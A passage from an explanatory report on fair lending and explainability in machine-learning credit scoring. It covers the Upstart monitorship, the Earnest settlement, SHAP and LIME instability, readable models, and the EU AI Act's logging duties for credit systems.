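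In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, Relman Colfax would choose its own tests after reviewing Upstart's data (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Upstart took part voluntarily, and Relman Colfax was not a supervisor and had no legal power over it. Upstart was separately giving the CFPB information, including advance notice of significant model changes, regular documentation and its own test results.

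The monitor had far deeper access than an ordinary examiner. It had a list of the model's variables and the lender's data on applicants, and it worked with machine learning specialists to build a close copy of the model for experiments. It could then repeat promising experiments on Upstart's own systems and see the effects on interest rates and refusals.

It first looked for proxies, which are variables that improve the predictions solely or largely because they stand in for a characteristic such as race. It tested how well Upstart's variables predicted race and national origin, and found that no single variable meaningfully predicted either. Later tests found no likely proxies for sex or age, although some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. Lenders often make such variables less predictive of age, for example by treating every account open for ten years or more as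 exactly ten years old.

But a machine learning model also combines its variables internally, and a combination may act as a proxy even when each variable alone is harmless. The monitor had no way to test these combinations, so it could not rule out proxies. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one. The monitor had the data, a working copy of the model, expert help and months of time, but the kind of model Upstart had chosen still limited what it could establish.

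The monitor then tested for disparate impact, which courts have traditionally assessed in three steps. The investigator asks whether the model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. For the first step, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and treated any ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. In the invented example above, the true ratio is 60% ÷ 80%, or 0.75, but the proportional method would make it 0.902, so the monitor would have missed that lender's disparity.

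For Black applicants to Upstart, the ratio was below 0.90. Relman Colfax withheld many exact figures from the public to protect Upstart's commercial information. It stressed that such a gap does not prove a violation, and that it often finds similar gaps when testing other lenders' models. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

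The choice of threshold affected how people described the results. The monitor found somewhat higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences fell below its threshold. When the monitorship ended, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) stated that the monitor had not found disparities in pricing.

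### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Relman Colfax assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate business need and went on to search for alternatives. It tried large numbers of combinations of Upstart's variables, retuned the model for each and measured both accuracy and approval gaps. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two of the results, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4. These are the estimated changes from Upstart's existing model:

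| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (points on Upstart's own scale) | 4.8 worse | 15.3 worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down about 3.6% | Down about 12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which the monitor knew was untrue. Upstart had repayment data only on people who had received loans, so nobody could know how well refused applicants would have repaid.

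The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But even though it worked alongside Upstart's engineers, Upstart updated its model before the monitor could finish the analysis, so the version it had examined was no longer in use. The monitor therefore recommended its method instead of a particular alternative, and asked Upstart to apply that method to future versions.

The two sides then disagreed about whether a model like Model 2 is as good as the one it would replace. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan data into parts, training the model on all but one of them and measuring its errors on the part it held back. It repeats this until it has held back every part once. Here is an invented example with five parts, in which a lower number is better:

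| Part held back | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

Relman Colfax would start with the existing model's five results, which have a standard deviation of about 22, so their average has a standard error of 22 ÷ √5, or about 10. With fresh data, the existing model's average would fall between 990 and 1,010 roughly 68% of the time. The alternative's average of 1,005 is inside that range, and Upstart had already accepted results in that range when it adopted the existing model. The monitor would therefore treat the two models as comparable.

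Upstart would look at the last column and conclude that the alternative is less accurate, because it did worse on every part of the data. It would consider the variation between the parts irrelevant, because both models were tested on the same borrowers.

Upstart seems to be right about the statistics. A difficult set of borrowers raises both models' errors, but this effect cancels out when the analyst compares the models directly. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. The firm calculated that with 15 results instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although neither model would have changed. Model 2 would then only just have qualified.

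But the monitor had some evidence that the difference, even if real, might be too small to matter. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts. The monitor acknowledged that the test was imperfect because it had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to drop. In a separate test, Model 2 was essentially as good as Upstart's model at predicting defaults alone.

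The monitor and Upstart continued to disagree about how much accuracy the law requires a lender to sacrifice. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that a lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, which would make even elaborate testing "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. Neither courts nor regulators had set a figure, and the monitor accepted that a court could side with Upstart. Further access would not have resolved the disagreement, because the parties were no longer arguing about what the model did.

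Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and better searches for alternatives. The monitor urged supervisors to review lenders' tests routinely and to publish the methods they expect. It added that a supervisor could do such testing with much less work, because the firm and Upstart had needed cumbersome safeguards to protect confidential data.

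### Earnest's missing reasons

Goldman and Upstart could both supply good records, but those of Earnest, a student loan company, were allegedly much worse. In July 2025, Earnest settled with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, agreeing to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations in detail, and Earnest denied them.

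When Earnest's staff manually rejected an applicant, they chose the reasons for the rejection notice from a drop-down menu. Its models used several facts about an applicant's education, such as the rank of the school, but versions of the menu left some out. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into how it had decided.

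A file like this is arguably worse for an examiner than an empty one, because it contains a specific reason in the correct format and nothing in it indicates that the reason is false. An examiner could find this out by comparing the menu with the model's list of variables, but only if the lender had kept old versions of both.

Staff could also overrule the model until 2018, and Earnest had no set practice for recording why they did so. In internal chats, some of them worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments. The office alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate decisions from this process, and that it never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, one model also used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The office alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

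Much of the settlement specifies the records Earnest must keep of its lending decisions. For every application, Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff or software used it, the decision, any price offered and the repayment history of any resulting loan. It must keep documentation of each decision for four years, almost twice as long as Regulation B requires. It must also keep an inventory of its lending models, with each model's parameters, training data and dates of use. An examiner could then match a refusal to the version of the model in use at the time, which Regulation B does not ensure.

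Earnest must also have methods for checking that every reason on every notice is accurate, and for ensuring that it uses "interpretable models". The settlement does not define the term, so Earnest and the office could disagree about which models qualify.

### The end of the effects test

In *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, the law firm Frost Brown Todd describes the Earnest case as part of a pattern in which states have acted while federal enforcement has shrunk. The federal government went further on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate impact claims, from Regulation B. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency now takes the position that ECOA does not recognise such claims.

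The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken this position on disparate impact in the law's nearly 50 years. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Consumer advocates argue in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending law.

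None of these changes removes the duty to keep applications or to give reasons for a refusal, so most of the evidence in an Apple Card investigation would still exist. A federal examiner could also still use a regression to look for intentional discrimination, because a lender would have to explain why it treated women worse than men with equivalent credit files. But a search for alternatives like the one at Upstart no longer has a basis in Regulation B. Disparate impact claims remain possible under some state laws and, in housing, under a separate law that the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of ECOA.

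In 2010, Congress told lenders to collect data on applications for small business credit, and a revised CFPB rule requires them to comply from 1 January 2028. Relman Colfax expected this data to include self-reported demographic information, as mortgage data already does. Examiners would then have much less need to guess a business owner's race from a name and address. However, under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, an unequal effect alone would no longer break that law.

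## Explaining a credit score: explanations added afterwards and models built to be readable

Earnest's software allegedly failed at times to find the reasons for a refusal, and other lenders with complex models have to solve the same problem. In November 2024, about 54% of European banks were using AI to assess borrowers, according to official figures cited by Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. A lender can keep the complex model and explain each decision afterwards with a separate method, or choose a model that people can read.

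### Shapley values

The best-known post hoc method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It is based on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for fairly dividing a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the players and the model's prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 10% for an applicant with neither high debt nor a short credit history. The risk is 20% with high debt only, 15% with a short history only, and 45% with both. An applicant who has both is 35 points riskier than one who has neither, and the lender wants to know how many of those points are due to her debt. The answer depends on which factor it adds first:

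| Order | Points added by debt | Points added by history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then history | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 25 (from 20% to 45%) |
| History first, then debt | 30 (from 15% to 45%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Shapley's solution is to take the average, so debt gets 20 points and history gets 15. The two add up to 35, and debt is the main reason. The general formula for factor i is:

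φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of factors, S is any set of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the factors in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before factor i. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when factor i is added to S. With two factors, the first bracket is always ½, so debt gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (45 − 15) = 20.

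The number of sets doubles with every extra factor. With 20 factors, there are more than 500,000 sets to check for each factor, and some credit models have hundreds of factors, so SHAP software usually works from a sample of the sets.

A more serious difficulty is that a credit model needs a value for every input, so the software can't leave out the applicant's debt. It fills the gap with values from other people, known as the reference or background data. The calculation above assumed a reference applicant with low debt and a long history. If the reference applicant has high debt instead, the starting risk is 20%, and giving this person the real applicant's debt changes nothing. Debt gets 0 points and history gets 25. The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to history, although the model, the applicant and the prediction are the same.

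Real reference data usually contain a mixture of people. If a share p of them have high debt and none has a short history, debt gets 20 × (1 − p) points and history gets 15 + 10p. History becomes the main reason when more than one in six people in the reference group have high debt.

US rules let lenders choose whether to compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed, according to Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. Two honest lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different main reasons for refusal. An examiner checking a reason months later needs to know which reference group the lender used, and a record of the inputs, model version and output won't include it.

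### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually one that adds up the effects of the factors, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It presents the largest effects as the explanation.

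The simple formula may fit the model badly. If LIME gave equal weight to the four cases in the example, it would also estimate that debt adds 20 points and history adds 15. But its formula would predict a risk of 40% for the applicant with both factors, when the model predicts 45%, because a formula that only adds effects can't represent the extra risk from combining them. Statisticians measure the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and would be 0.86 here. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median R² of only about 0.55 in its experiments. In a fifth of cases R² was below 0.5, so the formula accounted for less than half of the variation it was meant to explain.

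A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. If the lender in the example refuses anyone with a risk above 18%, the explanation is that it would have approved her if she had less debt, because that would have lowered her risk to 15%. A longer history alone would have left her risk at 20%. If the cut-off were 25%, either change would have been enough, and the lender could choose between two correct explanations.

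Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations do. Counterfactuals are also easier for examiners to check than a claim that debt contributed 20 points, because anyone with the stored model and inputs can make the stated change and see whether the decision flips. But a counterfactual can be correct and still useless, for example if it tells a 25-year-old that a 20-year credit history would have helped.

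### Tests on credit models

Blattner and Stark's study is the most useful evidence on how well these methods work in lending. In this joint project, FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and researchers at Stanford's business school built and tested several models using credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people, most of whom had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. Two of the models, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, were complex and used 652 inputs. A much simpler logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, used 44 inputs.

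The researchers then picked 3,000 people whose default risk XGBoost had put above 10%, and treated them as if they had been refused credit. Technology companies that sell explanation tools named the four factors that had counted most against each person, and the researchers did the same with free versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused person on the four named factors. If the model would have approved this lookalike, something other than those four factors must have mattered. In the other test, they improved the four factors and checked whether the model would now approve the person. The table gives the average results, with four randomly chosen factors for comparison:

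| Method | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: approved after improvement | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each factor raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random factors | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, this version of SHAP clearly found factors that mattered, while LIME was barely better than chance. LIME did much better on logistic regression, which is closer to the simple formulas LIME fits.

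Small choices in how SHAP was used made a big difference. Some tools ranked factors by the size of their SHAP values and ignored whether they had raised or lowered the risk, so a factor in the applicant's favour could appear among the reasons for refusing her. With the worst of these tools, the complex models would have approved 24% of the lookalikes. An examiner who is told that a lender "uses SHAP" therefore still needs to know how the lender picks its reasons from the SHAP values.

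Even the best tools rarely found factors that could reverse a refusal. One reason is that a model with hundreds of inputs gives each of them little weight, so four reasons on a notice can all be correct and still account for only a small part of the decision. Another is that inputs tend to move together in real life, whereas the test changed only the four named ones. The researchers also asked companies to find realistic changes that would get each person approved within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes often weren't enough.

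### When explanations disagree

Blattner and colleagues also compared the tools with each other. On the complex models, two tools that both used the better version of SHAP agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four factors, while two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. For logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. One tool may list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a refusal notice would probably describe both as late payments. When the researchers grouped similar factors together, agreement between the better SHAP tools on the complex models rose to about 2.3 out of four. Because the tools can still legitimately differ, an examiner who runs a different tool from the lender's and gets different reasons has not shown that the lender's notice was false.

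SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision when it is run more than once. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues ran SHAP several times on the same model and the same applicant, drawing a new sample of 100 reference people each time. In one example, a neural network assigned an applicant a high probability of being a bad risk. The top three reasons were the size of the loan, its duration and her existing credit lines in the first run, but her savings, her checking account and her credit history in the second.

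The problem varied widely between datasets. On a small set of German loans, the neural network's leading factor almost always stayed the same. On a larger public dataset called Give Me Some Credit, the leading factor differed between two runs 43% of the time, partly because several factors had nearly equal values and a slight change could reorder them. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of Taiwanese credit card defaults and found a related pattern, in which the strongest and weakest factors kept their ranks but others shifted. The first reason on a notice may often be less likely to change than the third or fourth.

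A lender can make its explanations repeatable by storing the sample of reference people and the other settings, so that an examiner could replay the explanation as well as the decision. But a replay would only confirm that the lender had reported what its software produced, and a different sample might have produced another reason. The lender could instead replace the reference people with a few typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the results much steadier, but that the top three factors often differed substantially from those obtained with the full reference data.

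The team recommends running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This looks practical for an examiner. The team needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 decisions, or roughly ten seconds each, so an examiner with similar equipment could explain a single refusal 100 times in under 20 minutes. If debt ranked first in 95 of the 100 runs, the lender's notice should mention it. If the top rank shifted among five factors, the right conclusion would be that the refusal had no single main reason.

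Researchers disagree on whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP did better than LIME, and that DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked factors almost at random in some tests. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rated LIME the most stable method on German credit data, and found that only six of LIME's top ten factors matched SHAP's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) judged both methods too unstable to use on two other financial datasets. These studies define stability differently, so a lender could probably find one that supports whichever tool it already uses.

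The lender's choice of model also affects how steady the explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) applied LIME to four models of the German loans, all built from decision trees. The explanations were steadiest for a random forest, which averages many separate trees, and least steady for LightGBM. A bank that expects to rely on post hoc explanations could test their steadiness before it chooses a model.

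### What supervisors can do with these methods

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with supervisors, list five limitations of post hoc methods:

- An explanation may not match how the model actually reached its decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.
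- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The last two are particularly awkward for an examiner because a firm with an interest in the answer can produce misleading explanations, and without an accepted measure of correctness the examiner would struggle to prove it.

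One response is for supervisors to run their own tests. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that would let them check whether a bank's AI model is transparent, fair and robust. The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and BIS has named the Saudi Central Bank as another partner. The partners planned to consult the banking industry over 12 months, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*. In August 2025, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had announced no results. The project is not intended to set standards, and banks will remain responsible for explaining their own models.

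With their own explanation tool, examiners would not have to rely on the bank's account. SHAP, LIME and most counterfactual methods need only black-box access, so a supervisor could use them without seeing a vendor's code. But the supervisor would still have to choose a reference group, and the results would still vary between runs.

### Models built to be readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from these failures. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) summarises her argument that high-stakes decisions should use models built to be interpretable. The argument is persuasive because a readable model's calculation is also its explanation. An explanation added afterwards is a simplified description of the model, so it will be wrong in some cases, and nobody can easily tell which.

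The oldest readable model in lending is the scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each fact and adds them up. Lenders usually derive the points from logistic regression:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are facts about the applicant and the b's are the weights. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default, so each factor multiplies those odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the others.

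In the earlier example, high debt raises the risk from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. A short history raises it from 10% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. An examiner can check this with a calculator. But a scorecard that fits those figures would multiply the two effects and predict a risk of 28% for someone with both factors, while the complex model predicts 45%. If the complex model is right, the scorecard badly underestimates the risk for the riskiest applicants.

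A generalised additive model gives each factor a curve instead of a fixed weight:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curve for debt might be flat up to a certain level and then rise steeply. The best-known modern model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed. Schwartz and colleagues explain that it learns the curves by fitting small decision trees to one factor at a time, over up to ten thousand rounds. The bank can then print each curve, and an examiner can read off exactly how much the applicant's debt added to her score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore describes the model's explanations of individual predictions as exact.

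The machine can also include terms for pairs of factors. In the example, a term for high debt combined with a short history would roughly double the odds for applicants with both, which brings the prediction back to 45%. The term would not show which factor was the main reason, because the extra risk comes from the combination, and the lender would still have to decide whom to compare the applicant with. But the examiner could see the term and ask how the lender had dealt with it, whereas SHAP software divides the extra risk between the factors before anyone sees the result.

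Other designs add limited complexity to a model that people can follow. Penalised logistic tree regression takes yes-or-no rules from very small decision trees and uses them as extra factors in a logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) keeps a logistic regression and adds a correction, whose weight depends on how uncertain the regression's prediction is for each applicant. The model also outputs a measure of how interpretable each prediction is, so an examiner could find the cases where the less readable correction mattered most.

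A lender can also constrain a complex model, commonly by allowing a factor to push the risk in only one direction, so that an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. One company in the FinRegLab study applied such rules to 187 of its model's 192 inputs. The resulting model is still too complicated to read, but an examiner can know, without testing every case, which way each constrained input can move the score.

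None of these designs stays readable if the lender puts in too many factors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. Schwartz and colleagues found a sensible use for post hoc methods in choosing which factors to keep. They trained XGBoost on data from Lending Club, an online lender, used SHAP to find the ten most useful of nearly 90 factors, and then trained readable models on those ten. If SHAP ranks a factor slightly wrongly, the lender may end up with a slightly worse model, but it won't give any applicant a false reason for a refusal.

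### How much accuracy readability costs

Researchers usually compare credit models by their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In the FinRegLab study, XGBoost scored 0.871 and logistic regression 0.820. Given 100 such pairs of borrowers, XGBoost would rank about 87 correctly and logistic regression about 82.

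Earlier results are similar. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls the advantage of such models over logistic regression "material but not overwhelming".

But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models, and the one in the FinRegLab study also had far fewer inputs than XGBoost. A better comparison comes from the six models that companies submitted to the study, one of which had only 20 inputs and was designed to be interpretable. The researchers hid which score belonged to which model, but the lowest was 0.844, so the 20-input model was at most 2.7 points behind XGBoost. Schwartz and colleagues report that their ten-factor models performed about as well as XGBoost on the Lending Club data, and *Pushing the Boundaries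 of Interpretability* makes the same claim for explainable boosting machines in general. On this evidence, a bank that chooses a good readable model gives up little accuracy and sometimes almost none.

Defenders of complex models reply that even a small gain matters when millions of people apply for loans. A lender that can't tell two applicants with short credit histories apart may refuse both, while a better model could show that one is likely to repay. Blattner and colleagues argue that machine learning could widen access to credit in this way, and their complex models generally did better than the simple ones on both accuracy and measures of disparity between groups. They warn against using their results on explanations as an argument against complexity. In their view, a short list of reasons is hard to produce because people's finances are complicated, and a simple model leaves out some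 of those complications.

This is a serious argument, because a readable model that wrongly refuses people harms them, however clear its explanations are. But the evidence on access is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The FinRegLab data have the same gap as Upstart's. Repayment records were missing for 32% of the people in the test data, mainly because lenders had refused them credit, and these are the people the claim about access concerns. The study also didn't try to measure the value of models that are readable from the start.

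### The Financial Stability Institute's compromise

In a 2026 survey of 300 bank executives, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, so there is reason for some caution about the figure.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose terms for trading some explainability for better performance. For important decisions, supervisors could start by requiring an inherently explainable model, or at least sufficiently informative post hoc methods, and probably several of them. A developer who wanted to use a complex model would have to justify it by comparing its performance with that of simpler ones. The supervisor could accept a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously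 and significantly better" and the risks of that particular use are acceptable.

The bank would need safeguards in return. These could include closer monitoring, better control of data, more human oversight and frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable, some run by outsiders. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme conditions. The bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly where a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank.

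The proposal is reasonable, but a lot depends on the comparison, and the paper gives no threshold for it. A bank could claim an advantage of five points for XGBoost over the FinRegLab logistic regression, but less than three over the readable model with 20 inputs. A bank that wants a complex model has an incentive to compare it with a weak one, so the supervisor should probably insist on a comparison with a good modern model.

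The safeguards also do more to prevent bad decisions than to explain them. Monitoring might show that a model has started to refuse too many people, but an examiner can't use it to find out why the model refused one applicant 18 months earlier. To explain that refusal, the bank would also have to keep the old model, the applicant's inputs, and the reference group and settings used to produce the explanation.

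Models that calculate how much capital a bank needs require different treatment. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. International rules let some banks use their own models for this calculation, and a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow complex AI models for only some types of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor.

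An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard method, which is the same for every bank, puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, and the bank's own model puts them at $60 billion. Basel III, the current international standard, sets the floor at 72.5% of the standard method's result, so the bank would have to use $72.5 billion. A hypothetical stricter floor of 85% for AI models would raise this to $85 billion.

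The floor protects the public even if nobody understands the model, because it limits the damage a wrong answer can do. It works because supervisors already have a standard calculation. They have none for whether a particular person deserves a loan, so a refused applicant has no similar protection from a model that nobody can explain.

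## The EU AI Act's logging and documentation duties for credit scoring

The Financial Stability Institute can only recommend safeguards for complex models, but the European Union has made some compulsory in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. A company that builds a credit scoring system will have to document how it works and design it to keep logs before any bank uses it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before then the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

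### Which credit systems count as high-risk

The logging and documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III of the Act, these include systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people rather than companies) or to establish their credit score. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give two reasons for this. A credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone contract as well as a loan, and a scoring system may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

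Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. A recital also exempts models that calculate how much capital a bank needs, but such a model would presumably still be high-risk if the bank also used it to approve personal loans.

The Act also makes a general exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that copies figures from a scanned payslip into an application form might qualify. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before launch. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's economic situation as profiling, so credit scoring almost certainly counts.

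A lender might argue instead that its scorecard isn't AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A scorecard whose points a credit officer set by hand would fall outside this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a scorecard whose points came from a logistic regression on past loans. If supervisors decided that it didn't, banks would have a legal reason to choose readable models, but examiners would lose the Act's logs for those models.

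Most uses of AI in finance fall outside the Act's high-risk class. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (2025), Denis Beau, who chairs the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, names two main uses inside it: assessing individuals for loans, and assessing risks and setting prices in health and life insurance. Automated trading, business lending, anti-money-laundering controls and car insurance are outside it, although Beau thinks AI could pose significant risks there too.

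### What the builder and the bank must do

The Act divides its duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both. A deployer that substantially modifies a system it bought becomes its provider.

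The provider must write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date (Article 11). This must include the version and how it relates to earlier ones, the general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people. An examiner could learn from this how the model was meant to work, but not which version refused a particular applicant. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form, which the European Commission still has to design. Examiners may therefore get the least detail about small vendors' systems, which banks are also likely to know least about.

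The provider must build in automatic logging (Article 12) and write instructions for the bank (Article 13). The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, the input data the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output. The system has to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. These requirements seem to allow either readable models or complex models with explanations added afterwards.

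Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make the decision.

Before launch, the provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems but not for credit scoring. An examiner may therefore be the first outsider to check a scoring system, after it has already scored thousands of people.

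The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after launch (Article 18). Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Financial institutions instead keep the logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires, so how long a bank must keep them depends on that law. The six-month minimum would be far too short for the loan in the first section, which an examiner opened after 18 months.

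The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use (Article 72). The bank must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisor.

Existing financial rules absorb several of these duties:

| Duty | Provider | Bank as deployer | Special rule for financial institutions |
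|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Write it and keep it for ten years | None | A bank that is the provider keeps it with its financial services records |
| Logs | Build in logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls | Keep them with financial services records |
| Instructions | Write them | Follow them | None |
| Human oversight | Design the controls | Assign competent staff | None |
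| Quality management (Article 17) | Run a system that covers design, testing and data | None | Following financial governance rules is enough, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reports |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data | Watch for problems and report them | A provider may use its existing monitoring system if protection is equivalent; a deployer complies by following financial governance rules |

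The special rule for providers' monitoring is in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, which reproduces that part of the Act. These rules spare a bank from running two control systems for one model. But Beau points out that financial regulation is technology-neutral, which means it sets goals such as sound risk management and applies regardless of the tools a bank uses. It may not specify what an AI log should contain.

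### The refused loan under Article 12

The logging duty itself is short. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must record events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified
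- the provider's monitoring after launch
- the bank's monitoring of the system in use

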